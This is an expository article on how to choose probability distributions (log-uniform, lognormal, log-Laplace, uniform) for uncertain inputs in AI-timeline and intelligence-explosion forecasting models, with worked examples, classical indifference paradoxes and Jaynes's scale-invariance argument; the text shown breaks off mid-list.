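# Choosing probability distributions for uncertain inputs in AI forecasting models

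## What an input distribution is and what it does to a forecast

Quantitative forecasts of AI progress usually come from a model, which is a formula or chain of formulas that calculates the date of a milestone from a few inputs. The milestone might be the automation of AI research, or "transformative AI", meaning AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Typical inputs are the amount of computation needed to train a system that reaches the milestone, the growth of spending on training, and the speed at which algorithms improve. Nobody knows most of these numbers, so forecasters give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which spreads a total probability of one over the values the input could have. The model then produces a distribution over dates instead of a single year.

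This kind of forecast grew out of a simpler one. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010 based on the number of operations per second that a human brain performs. In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain-like system and compared that with a growing supply of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms. Tom Davidson's later model of AI takeoff and the AI Futures Project's model both use the same comparison.

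That model has 33 parameters. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, describes a deliberately simplified alternative with 8. Thomas Kwa, who built the simpler model, calls the assumptions behind its parameters "basically educated guesses". The AI Futures Project likewise writes that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest came from intuition. For inputs like these, the modeller must also use judgment to choose the shape of the distribution.

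### From inputs to a distribution of dates

A toy model with two uncertain inputs can show how input distributions affect a forecast. The first input is the compute requirement, which is the training compute needed to reach the milestone with the algorithms of a stated year, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). The second is the yearly growth of effective compute in the largest training run. Both are expressed in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so a requirement of 10^31 FLOP is entered as 31, and a growth rate of 1 means effective compute grows tenfold each year. Suppose the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP.

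```
R = random draw of the compute requirement (power of ten)
g = random draw of the growth rate (OOM per year)
T = (R − 27) / g     (years until the milestone)
```

When the inputs have only a few possible values, the forecast can be calculated by hand. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 10^29, 10^31 or 10^33 FLOP, and growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1 OOM a year. The six combinations give waiting times of 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 and 12 years, so the milestone has a three-in-six chance of arriving within five years. Applying the formula to average inputs does not generally give the average waiting time. Here, the average exponent (31) and the average growth rate (0.75 OOM a year) give 5.3 years, while the six waiting times average 6.

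If only the highest requirement rises, from 10^33 to 10^37, the waiting times become 2, 4, 4, 8, 10 and 20 years. The chance of an arrival within five years stays the same, but the mean wait rises from 6 years to 8 and the longest from 12 to 20.

Real inputs can take infinitely many values, so a Monte Carlo model samples combinations of them instead of listing every one. The standard procedure appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide for measurement laboratories from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). The analyst chooses a number of trials, draws a value for every input in each trial, runs the formula on each set of draws, and sorts the results. The share of results at or before a given year estimates the probability of the milestone by that year. Inputs that depend on one another need to be drawn from a joint distribution. For example, if fast growth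 in spending tends to go with fast algorithmic progress, independent draws will produce too few trials in which both are fast or both are slow.

The formula and the input distributions together determine exactly one output distribution, as OIML points out, and a simulation approximates it by random sampling. More draws make the approximation more precise, but they don't correct errors in the inputs. An estimated probability near 50% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 40 draws, the number of trajectories that METR plots, and about half a point with 10,000.

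A 2023 model from the research institute Epoch AI does the same thing on a larger scale. Each trial, or "rollout", draws a compute requirement, growth rates for spending, a rate and a ceiling for algorithmic progress, and several other inputs. For each year, the program then multiplies the dollars spent on the largest training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the gain from better algorithms. Transformative AI counts as achievable once the product exceeds the compute requirement. This happened by 2030 in 57% of rollouts, by 2050 in 85% and by 2100 in 91%.

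The toy model's structure also works without compute. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a recent revision of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, includes a three-parameter model based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at AI companies. One of the forecasters estimates that uplift is 2 now and would be 20 with a fully automated coder, and that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Replacing each of the three estimates with a distribution gives the same model as the toy one, in different units.

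### Reading a distribution

The cumulative probability at a value is the probability that the quantity is at most that value. Forecasters often publish their views in this form. For example, Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* includes a personal forecast, made in May 2023, that transformative AI had an 18% chance of arriving before 2030, 34% before 2035, 50% before 2045 and 78% before 2100.

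Density is the rate at which cumulative probability increases (its derivative). That forecast gains 16 percentage points between 2030 and 2035, or 3.2 a year, but only 7 points between 2050 and 2060, or 0.7 a year. A graph of the density therefore shows a hump in the near future and a long slope to the right. The peak is at 2029, sixteen years before the date by which the author gave arrival a 50% chance, so anyone who judges the forecast by its peak will badly misread it.

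A quantile is the value that has a given probability below it. The 10th percentile has 10% of the probability below it, and the median has 50%. By convention, an 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, leaving 10% on each side, though other intervals also contain 80% of the probability. In Epoch AI's Monte Carlo model, the 80% interval for the date ran from 2025 to 2084 and the median was 2029, so the interval extended 4 years before the median and 55 years after it. The parts of a distribution far from its middle are its tails, and here the late tail is much longer than the early one.

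Many inputs to AI forecasting models span such wide ranges that a logarithmic scale suits them better than a linear one. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so 10^28 is as far from 10^29 as 10^35 is from 10^36. The choice of scale changes the midpoint of a range. For example, Epoch AI gave an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46% for the largest share of gross world product that anyone would spend on a training run. The midpoint of that interval is 0.74% on a linear scale and 0.14% on a logarithmic one, and Epoch AI used 0.14% as its median.

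### One unknown number or many different cases

The same curve can describe either variability or uncertainty. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), written for the agency's risk assessors, distinguishes the two. Variability is real difference between members of a population, such as the body weights of adults. Uncertainty is lack of knowledge, for instance about the mean concentration of a pollutant at one site. Further measurement can reduce uncertainty, but it can only improve the description of variability.

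A compute requirement is uncertain rather than variable, because it has a single unknown value once the milestone is defined and the year of the algorithms is fixed. A 10% probability that it exceeds 10^36 FLOP describes a forecaster's state of knowledge, not the share of milestones that need that much. Training compute does vary among the models released in a given year, and a histogram would describe that variation well, but it would not be a good description of anyone's uncertainty about the requirement for a milestone that none of those models has reached.

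All this depends on defining the input precisely. If "the requirement" could mean either the smallest training run that would suffice or the run some company will actually carry out, the distribution mixes uncertainty about the world with ambiguity in the question. Epoch AI's compute-based framework defines the requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before transformative AI, assuming that nobody acts to delay it.

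### Three families fitted to one interval

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives an 80% interval of 10^28 to 10^36 FLOP for a compute requirement. People have held similar estimates. In the same May 2023 framework, Epoch AI reported a distribution centred near 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about 3 orders of magnitude. If that distribution is normal on a log scale, its 80% interval is roughly 10^28.2 to 10^35.8 FLOP.

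A Monte Carlo model draws from a complete distribution, but an interval is only two numbers. To get a distribution, the forecaster picks a family, which is a set of distributions that share one formula and differ only in their parameters, and then finds the member that matches the interval. This section uses three families, all symmetric around 10^32 on the logarithmic scale.

The log-uniform distribution assigns equal probability to each order of magnitude between two bounds. The stated 80% interval spans eight orders of magnitude, so each gets 10%. The remaining 20% covers one more order of magnitude on each side, which puts the bounds at 10^27 and 10^37.

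A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. The 90th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. Here that distance is 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), so the standard deviation is 4 / 1.28 = 3.12 OOM.

In log space, the log-Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and heavier tails than the lognormal. The probability of a value more than d OOM from the median on one side is ½ · e^(−d/b), where b sets the width. Setting this to 10% at d = 4 gives b = 4 / ln 5 = 2.49 OOM.

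| Family | Fitted parameters | Within 1 OOM of 10^32 | Below 10^27 | Above 10^38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | bounds 10^27 and 10^37 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Lognormal | standard deviation 3.12 OOM | 25% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Log-Laplace | b = 2.49 OOM | 33% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

The three distributions have the same 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile. They differ between those points, but not by much for a quantity this uncertain. The 25th percentile is 10^29.5 for the log-uniform, 10^29.9 for the lognormal and 10^30.3 for the log-Laplace, and a forecaster is unlikely to have beliefs precise enough to choose between these values.

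The distributions disagree much more outside the interval. The forecaster gave a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds 10^36 FLOP but did not say how that probability is spread above 10^36. A log-uniform distribution puts all of it between 10^36 and 10^37 and treats anything higher as impossible, which is a much stronger claim than the forecaster made. Cotra's report included a requirement of about 10^41 FLOP, based on biological evolution. The probability of exceeding that level is zero under the log-uniform, 0.2% under the lognormal and 1.3% under the log-Laplace. The last two figures differ almost sevenfold, and the forecaster's interval provides no basis for choosing between them.

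Low draws cause a more immediate problem because some put the milestone in the past. In the toy model, where the largest run so far has reached 10^27 FLOP, this happens in 5.5% of lognormal draws and 6.7% of log-Laplace draws. A forecaster who can see that the milestone has not happened will want to remove that probability, for instance by truncation, which cuts the distribution off at a bound and scales up the rest.

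EPA's guide says that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes, and the running example is consistent with this. If the forecaster had put the upper end of the interval at 10^38 instead of 10^36, the probability above 10^38 would be 10% in every family, more than twice the largest figure in the table's last column. So the interval deserves the most care. But the guide also warns that assumptions about shape can have a large influence on the shape of the output, and that analysts typically know least about the tails of their inputs. The choice of family probably matters little to a forecaster who wants a median date, but it largely determines the probability of a very early or very late arrival. The number of years the choice adds or removes also depends on the growth rate.

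### The order of decisions

The example also suggests an order in which to work. The scale comes first, because the meanings of "symmetric", "middle" and "evenly spread" depend on whether the forecaster works in FLOP or in powers of ten. The distribution family comes next, and EPA recommends choosing it by asking whether some mechanism favours a particular shape, whether the quantity has natural limits, and whether it is skewed. Fitting is then mostly calculation, as it was above. After the fit, it helps to check the tails, since they contain probabilities that nobody stated, and to set bounds where evidence or logic rules values out.

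The last step is to test the choice by changing one distribution, leaving the others alone and running the model again. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for exploring Davidson's model, includes two such runs. One summarises 10,000 samples of the model's parameters. The other, labelled "aggressive", differs only in the distribution for the compute requirement.

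## Why "equally likely" depends on the units used

For a continuous input, "equally likely" has no definite meaning until the forecaster picks a scale, because a distribution that is uniform on one scale can be uneven on another. This matters most when a forecaster knows little about an input except that it lies between two bounds. Treating every value between them as equally likely is then the obvious choice, and it seems to favour none.

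### The principle of indifference

Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. The cases must be "equally possible", by which he meant that we are equally undecided about them. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, gave this rule its modern name, the principle of indifference. Under this principle, alternatives are equally probable relative to what someone knows if they know no reason to prefer one to another.

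The rule needs a list of cases, and even a simple problem can have more than one. Laplace asks for the chance of at least one head in two throws of a coin. Three of the four possible sequences contain a head, so the answer is 3/4. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert counted only three cases, since a head on the first throw settles the matter, and got 2/3. Laplace could correct him because "heads first" combines two of the four equally likely sequences. Without that kind of background knowledge, the rule gives no way to choose between the lists. In an example from Keynes, someone who knows nothing about the size or population of countries judges a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. Together, these judgments make him twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But the rule also makes the British Isles and France equally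 likely.

A continuous quantity has no separate cases to count, so people usually give equal probability to intervals of equal length. Van Fraassen's *Indifference*, a chapter of a 1989 book, gives an example of what goes wrong. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of at most 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm?

Suppose a factory makes cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and we want the probability that a cube's edge is shorter than 1 cm. If all edge lengths are equally likely, the probability is 1/2. The edge is shorter than 1 cm exactly when the area of a face is below 1 cm², and that area can be up to 4 cm², so if all areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The volume can be up to 8 cm³, and treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8. These probabilities differ even though the event and the information about the factory are the same.

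Joseph Bertrand had published a geometric version of the problem in 1889. Draw a chord at random across a circle of radius R. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle with its corners on the edge? Each side of that triangle passes R/2 from the centre, so a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes closer than that. "At random" allows at least three calculations:

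- Let every distance between the chord and the centre, from 0 to R, be equally likely. Half of these distances are below R/2, so the probability is 1/2.
- Let the ends of the chord fall anywhere on the circumference. Put a corner of the triangle at one end. The chord is longer than a side only if its other end lands on the arc between the two opposite corners, which is a third of the circumference. The probability is 1/3.
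- Let the midpoint of the chord fall anywhere inside the circle. The chord is long enough if the midpoint lands in the inner circle of radius R/2, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Bertrand and most later writers concluded that the question was badly posed, because "at random" does not specify the method of selection. Van Fraassen answers that this gives up the principle, because it was supposed to supply a distribution precisely when the problem did not state one.

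### A doubling time between 2.5 and 9 months

The classical example closest to an AI forecast is one Keynes took from Johannes von Kries. Suppose a substance has a specific volume (volume per unit of mass) between 1 and 3. A flat distribution over specific volume gives a 50% chance that it is below 2. Density is one divided by specific volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1, and a flat distribution over density gives a 75% chance that specific volume is below 2.

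Doubling times and growth rates are related in the same way. Suppose a forecaster believes that some measure of AI progress doubles every 2.5 to 9 months and has no view about where in that range the truth lies. The same range is 1.33 to 4.8 doublings a year. A doubling time below 4.5 months corresponds to more than 2.67 doublings a year, and its probability can be calculated in three ways:

```
flat in doubling time:    (4.5 − 2.5) / (9 − 2.5)         = 31%
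flat in its logarithm:    ln(4.5 / 2.5) / ln(9 / 2.5)     = 46%
flat in growth rate:      (4.8 − 2.67) / (4.8 − 1.33)     = 62%
```

Some forecasters think in yearly growth factors instead. Here the factor runs from 2.5 to 28, and a flat distribution over that range puts 85% of the probability on doubling times below 4.5 months.

The choice of units can change a forecast date. In the coding-uplift model from the AI Futures Project's update, uplift minus one has to double about 4.25 times before AI fully automates coding. If the other inputs are fixed, the median wait for full automation depends only on the median doubling time.

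| Flat distribution over | Chance of doubling time below 4.5 months | Median doubling time | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 31% | 5.8 months | 24 months |
| Logarithm of doubling time | 46% | 4.7 months | 20 months |
| Doublings per year | 62% | 3.9 months | 17 months |
| Yearly growth factor | 85% | 3.1 months | 13 months |

The ends of this range differ by a factor of only 3.6, and the disagreement is far larger when a range spans several orders of magnitude. If a compute requirement lies between 10^28 and 10^36 FLOP, a distribution that is flat in FLOP puts 90% of the probability in the top order of magnitude, while one that is flat in the exponent puts 12.5% there.

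Converting a distribution from one scale to another causes no trouble in itself. Fisher (1930) pointed out in *Inverse probability* that anyone who knows the distribution of a group of men's times over 100 yards can work out the distribution of their speeds. The two distributions will have different forms, and the mean speed will generally not correspond to the mean time. For example, the log-uniform distribution in the table has a mean doubling time of 5.1 months, but its mean growth rate is equivalent to a doubling every 4.4 months. Someone could observe the distribution of the runners' times, but the forecaster has no such distribution to convert and must choose the scale on which to assume a flat one.

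### Deriving the 1/x rule

The physicist Edwin Jaynes made the best-known attempt to settle the choice of units by argument. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) proposed applying indifference to problems instead of events, so that someone with the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. Jaynes then looked for what he called transformation groups, which are sets of transformations that turn a problem into an equivalent one.

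For a positive quantity such as a doubling time, the relevant transformation is a change of units. Jaynes imagined two observers whose watches run at different speeds. Similarly, suppose one forecaster measures the doubling time as x months, while another uses a different unit and gets ax, where a is the conversion factor. Their probability densities are f and g, respectively.

```
a · g(ax) = f(x)      both densities describe the same belief
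g = f                 both forecasters are equally ignorant of the scale
a · f(ax) = f(x)      so this must hold for every positive a
f(a) = f(1) / a       setting x = 1
```

The density must therefore be proportional to 1/x. Equal ratios then get equal probability, so the range from 1 to 2 months is as likely as the range from 10 to 20. Over all positive numbers the total probability would be infinite, but between a lower bound L and an upper bound U the rule gives

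```
P(x < t) = ln(t / L) / ln(U / L)
```

This is the log-uniform distribution, which some published AI models use for inputs that span several orders of magnitude.

Multiplying t, L and U by a constant leaves both ratios in the formula unchanged, so the units don't matter. Raising x to a power multiplies both logarithms by the same number, which cancels. Taking reciprocals swaps the bounds and gives the same probability for the same event. Van Fraassen checks this on the cubes. If edges lie between 1 and 3 cm, the chance of an edge below 2 cm is ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%. If face areas lie between 1 and 9 cm², the chance of a face area below 4 cm² is also 63%. Likewise, the doubling time in the example has a 46% chance of being below 4.5 months whether the forecaster starts from the doubling time or from the growth rate.

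Harold Jeffreys had already recommended 1/x for positive quantities because it keeps the same form when the quantity is raised to a power. In *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, Jeffreys (1946) found a rule that gives equivalent distributions under every smooth change of parameter. The Jeffreys prior (a prior is a distribution held before seeing the data) is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to a small change in the parameter.

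The rule gives 1/x again if x is a scale parameter, meaning that x sets the typical size of a measurement y and the ratio y/x has a fixed probability density h. The logarithm of the density of y is ln h(y/x) − ln x. Its derivative with respect to x is 1/x times an expression that depends only on y/x. The square of this derivative, averaged over y, is a constant divided by x², and the square root of that is proportional to 1/x.

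But the general rule depends on a model of how the data arise, which Jeffreys called a law of chance. If the data are waiting times whose typical length is the doubling time, the prior is 1/x and the answer is 46%. If the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of a growing quantity, the growth rate is the slope of the line. With normal errors of fixed size, the Fisher information is the same for every slope, so the Jeffreys prior is flat in the growth rate and the answer is 62%. Both priors follow correctly from the rule. For the compute requirement of a milestone that nobody has reached, the rule cannot give a prior until the modeller supplies a model connecting the requirement to some kind of data.

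### What the 1/x argument leaves open

The argument does not determine the bounds, which matter as much as the scale. In the original cube problem, the edge could be arbitrarily short, so the log-uniform distribution gives no answer. If the shortest possible edge is 0.5 cm, the chance of an edge below 1 cm is 50%. If it is 0.1 cm, the chance is 77%, and at 0.01 cm it is 87%. For the doubling time, lowering the bottom of the range from 2.5 months to 1 raises the chance of a value below 4.5 months from 46% to 68%. Raising the top from 9 months to 18 instead lowers the chance from 46% to 30%.

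Bounds also weaken the case for flatness. The derivation assumed ignorance of the time scale, but a forecaster who is sure that the doubling time lies between 2.5 and 9 months is not ignorant of it. If the forecaster converts the bounds along with everything else, even the ordinary uniform distribution passes the test of changing units, putting 31% of the probability below 4.5 months whether the calculation is in months or years. It fails only under powers and reciprocals. A distribution with a triangular peak in the middle of the logarithmic range passes all of these tests, and it puts 42% below 4.5 months. So the invariances alone don't require the log-uniform. Choosing it also requires the claim that 2.5 to 3 months is as likely as 7.5 to 9 months because the ratios are equal, and a forecaster can make that claim only if they have no reason to favour the middle of the range.

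Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, objects to the derivation even when the quantity has no bounds. If one observer measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the number of minutes is a sixtieth of the number of seconds. Swapping the two descriptions therefore changes something, and it isn't clear that the observers are in the same state of knowledge. Norton accepts that Jaynes's assumption is plausible but thinks it much weaker than a perfect symmetry. A quantity and its reciprocal can be perfectly symmetric, for instance when both range from 1/2 to 2, but Norton shows that infinitely many distributions, of which 1/x is the most familiar, respect that symmetry.

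The rule also fails if the forecaster applies it to the wrong positive number. A distribution that is flat in the logarithm of the yearly growth factor is flat in the growth rate, so it gives 62% instead of 46%. Jaynes's derivation of 1/x gives a good reason to apply the rule to the doubling time instead. Changing the unit of time multiplies a doubling time by a constant, as the derivation requires, but raises a growth factor to a power.

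The 1/x rule gives inconsistent answers for proportions. Van Fraassen, following Peter Milne, considers a 10 cc mixture of wine and water that contains at least 1 cc of each, and asks how likely it is that water makes up at least half. The share of water lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the 1/x rule gives 27%. The ratio of wine to water lies between 1/9 and 9, and the same rule gives 50%. A model with an input for the share of research work that AI performs has the same problem, since the modeller could just as well use the ratio of automated to human work. Norton quotes Jaynes's 1973 conclusion that the wine and water problem leaves so much unspecified that no solution can satisfy all the symmetries. Jaynes never found a general way round this. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his last book, still describes the translation of prior information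 into probabilities as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

Jaynes had his best success with Bertrand's chords. In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) noted that the question doesn't mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so a definite answer can't depend on them. If orientation and size don't matter, the chord's midpoint must lie within a distance r of the centre with probability (r/R)^q, where R is the circle's radius and q is positive. This rules out the answer of 1/3. If the answer also has to stay the same when the circle shifts slightly, q must be 1, and the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a 5-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses agreed closely with the predictions.

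Drory (2015) disputes that the symmetries force this result. People can formalize the symmetries in different ways, depending on how they imagine the chords being generated, and can get any of the three classical answers. Even if Jaynes was right about the straws, the experiment worked because someone tossing straws lacks the skill to favour one small circle over its neighbour. No comparable process scatters doubling times across a range, so there is no physical reason to expect the true doubling time to follow a distribution based on the forecaster's ignorance.

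### Maximum entropy

Another common recommendation is to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, among those that fit the known facts. With a finite list of outcomes the entropy is −Σ p log p, and if the forecaster knows nothing else the maximum gives every outcome the same probability. Jaynes championed this principle too, but he saw that the formula doesn't carry over to continuous quantities as it stands, because its value changes with the scale. His corrected version is

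```
H = −∫ p(x) · log( p(x) / m(x) ) dx
```

where m(x), the base measure, describes how densely the possible cases lie along the scale. The corrected entropy is the same on every scale, but the forecaster now has to supply m. If only the bounds are known, the distribution with the greatest entropy is simply m, cut off at the bounds and rescaled to sum to one. For the doubling time, a constant m gives 31%, m proportional to 1/x gives 46%, and m proportional to 1/x² (which is the same as being flat in the growth rate) gives 62%. Adding a fact such as a known mean changes the result by an exponential factor, but m remains inside it.

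Jaynes acknowledged this and used transformation groups to provide m. Maximum entropy is therefore useful for adding stated facts to a starting distribution, but a modeller who defends a flat input by saying it "maximises entropy" is only restating the choice of scale.

### The view that ignorance has no distribution

Norton draws a more radical conclusion from the paradoxes. The less someone knows, the more descriptions of the problem look equivalent to them, and each equivalence restricts the distribution until none satisfies every restriction. Suppose someone knows only that x lies between 0 and 1. Replacing x by 1 − x gives an equivalent problem, and so does replacing it by 1 − √(2x − x²), because each replacement keeps the range and undoes itself when repeated. If 1 − x must have the same distribution as x, then values above 0.5 are as probable as values below 0.5. By the other replacement,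 they are also as probable as values below 0.134. So there is no probability between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument at other points leaves no probability anywhere, which is impossible because the total must be 1.

Norton argues that the principle of indifference is sound and that the mistake is to insist on a probability distribution. On his account, someone completely ignorant should have the same degree of belief in every claim that could be true or false, including "below 4.5 months" and "below 6 months". Probabilities can't do this in general, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims have to add up to the probability that one of them is true.

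Supporters of imprecise probability make a smaller change and represent a state of belief by a set of probability distributions. If the set contains all three distributions in the doubling-time calculation, the chance of a value below 4.5 months is somewhere from 31% to 62%. But it is hard to decide which distributions to leave out. If the set contains every distribution between 2.5 and 9 months, the chance is anywhere from 0 to 100%, and no forecast follows. *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference* defends representing ignorance with a single distribution instead.

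Norton's criticism is persuasive as an account of ignorance, but it is of limited help to someone building a Monte Carlo model, because a program can't draw values without a distribution. Complete ignorance is also rare in practice. A forecaster who can put bounds on a doubling time has usually looked at some trends and could say more if asked the right questions.

### Picking a scale

Van Fraassen concludes that symmetry can determine the probabilities only after someone has chosen a model of the problem, and that this choice is a substantive assumption. The scale of an input is the same sort of assumption, so the forecaster should choose it based on what they know about the quantity. One workable procedure has five steps.

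1. Write the bounds in every form that people use for the quantity. Here they are 2.5 to 9 months, 1.33 to 4.8 doublings a year, and growth of 2.5 to 28 times a year. Sometimes a bound that looked reasonable in one form looks absurd in another.

2. Ask how the quantity comes about. If several sources of growth combine, such as higher spending and better algorithms, their growth rates add up and the growth rate is a natural scale. If the main worry is being wrong by some factor in either direction, use the logarithm. A duration made up of successive stages, each with its own length, is easier to judge in months.

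3. Test the candidate on narrow ranges. A flat distribution over doubling time gives 15% to the range from 2.5 to 3.5 months and 15% to the range from 8 to 9. The log-uniform gives them 26% and 9%, and a flat growth rate gives them 40% and 5%. Most people will find that they disagree with at least one of these pairs.

4. State the resulting belief as quantiles. They carry over between scales exactly, unlike means: if 4.5 months is the 40th percentile of the doubling time, then 2.67 doublings a year is the 60th percentile of the growth rate. A forecaster whose median is 5 months can also see from the table that a flat doubling time and a flat growth rate both miss it by more than the log-uniform does.

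5. Give a distribution to one form only and have the program convert every draw into the others. If two scales still seem equally defensible, run the model on both and publish both results.

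## Spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude

The log-uniform distribution needs only two numbers, the lowest and highest plausible values, which makes it a tempting default for any input that nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. Critics of this default think it ignores things the forecaster knows.

### Density, median and mean

If a quantity x lies between L and U, the log-uniform distribution has these properties:

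```
density     f(x) = 1 / (x · ln(U/L))
quantile    Q(p) = L · (U/L)^p
median      √(L · U)
mean        (U − L) / ln(U/L)
```

The median is the geometric mean of the bounds, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. A program can draw values by picking p at random between 0 and 1 and putting it into the quantile formula. Since equal ratios get equal probability, each of the four doublings between 2 and 32 gets 25%.

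The mean is always higher than the median. With bounds of 2 and 32, the mean is 10.8 and the median is 8, but the gap grows quickly as the range widens. For a compute requirement between 10^27 and 10^37 FLOP, the median is 10^32 and the mean is 4.3 × 10^35, more than 4,000 times higher. About 86% of draws fall below that mean, and draws in the top order of magnitude contribute 90% of its value. A modeller who replaces the distribution with its mean in FLOP is therefore using a number that depends almost entirely on the upper bound.

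### A model with four flat inputs

The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses log-uniform distributions for three of its four inputs. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems doing AI research improve AI software, which makes the systems better at research. The simulation starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the model holds computing hardware constant.

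| Input | Lower bound | Median | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The speed-up compares the pace of software progress just after full automation with the pace from 2020 to 2024. The second input, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. The third, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if the amount of parallel research labour suddenly doubles.

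Forethought measures the distance to the limits in years of progress and gives it a uniform distribution from 6 to 16 years. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a year of progress is one order of magnitude. Measured as an efficiency gain, the same distribution is log-uniform from 10^6 to 10^16.

Each simulation draws the four inputs and then follows software from one doubling to the next:

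```
first doubling time = 3 months / speed-up
next doubling time  = current doubling time × 2^(p · (1/r − 1))
r falls by a fixed amount per doubling, reaching 0 at the limit
```

With median inputs, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. If r starts at 3.6, the second doubling takes 14% less time than the first, and if r starts at 0.4, it takes 37% more. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when below 1. Since r falls as software nears its limit, every run eventually slows down.

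At least three years' worth of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of simulations, and within four months in 41%. At least ten years' worth happened within one year in 18% of simulations, and within four months in 12%. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously.

### Results that follow from the bounds

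Forethought also gives a probability of about 60% that software progress will accelerate after the initial jump. In the model, this means that r starts above 1, so the probability follows from the bounds without any simulation:

```
P(r > 1) = ln(3.6 / 1) / ln(3.6 / 0.4) = 1.28 / 2.20 = 58%
```

Forethought set these bounds by multiplying and dividing a central estimate of 1.2 by three. A factor of two would have given 63%, and a factor of ten would have given 54%, so the width of the range has only a modest effect.

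The central estimate matters more. Forethought started from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled this because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. It lowered the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, it lowered the figure to 1.2 because returns would worsen before full automation arrives. Without that last adjustment, the same factor of three gives a 74% chance of acceleration.

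The one-year results are also close to what the bounds imply. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of AI progress takes six years of software progress. If the pace stayed constant after the initial jump, fitting that into one year would take a speed-up of at least 6, which has a probability of ln(32/6) / ln(16), or 60%, under the log-uniform distribution. Ten years of AI progress would take a speed-up of at least 20, which has a probability of 17%. The full simulation gave 57% and 18%.

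Some of this agreement is luck, because the simulation mixes runs that accelerate with runs that slow down. The shortcut fails for four-month periods, where it gives 21% and 0% instead of 41% and 12%, because many runs reach the necessary pace only by accelerating.

These shortcuts make it easy to try other distributions. In the next table, each lognormal has 5% of its probability below the lower bound and 5% above the upper bound. Each uniform distribution is flat on the ordinary scale between the same bounds.

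| Event | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| r above 1 (progress accelerates) | 58% | 61% | 81% |
| Speed-up of at least 6 (3 years in one, at constant pace) | 60% | 63% | 87% |
| Speed-up of at least 20 (10 years in one) | 17% | 14% | 40% |
| Speed-up of at least 60 (30 years in one) | 0 | 0.8% | 0 |

Replacing the flat distribution with a bell-shaped one on the logarithmic scale changes the first three probabilities by only about 3 percentage points. Moving to the ordinary scale changes them by more than 20 points, partly because it raises the median speed-up from 8 to 17 and the median of r from 1.2 to 2. A modeller could also make 1/r flat, because the formula for the doubling time contains 1/r, and the chance of acceleration would then be about 33%. For these questions, then, choosing the logarithmic scale matters far more than choosing a flat shape. The shape does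 matter in the last row, because a log-uniform distribution gives no probability to values outside its bounds.

### Is the forecaster really ignorant of the scale?

Few forecasters are as ignorant of an input's scale as the argument for 1/x assumes. Forethought, for example, collected several estimates of the initial speed-up before choosing its bounds:

- Five researchers who estimated the total speed-up directly gave answers that imply about 10 for software.
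- When the researchers estimated the sources of speed-up separately, their answers implied 28.
- A survey about working with less compute implied 21.
- A simple economic model of research gave 15.
- An analysis of specific sources of speed-up gave 5 for a somewhat weaker AI system and 417 for a stronger one.

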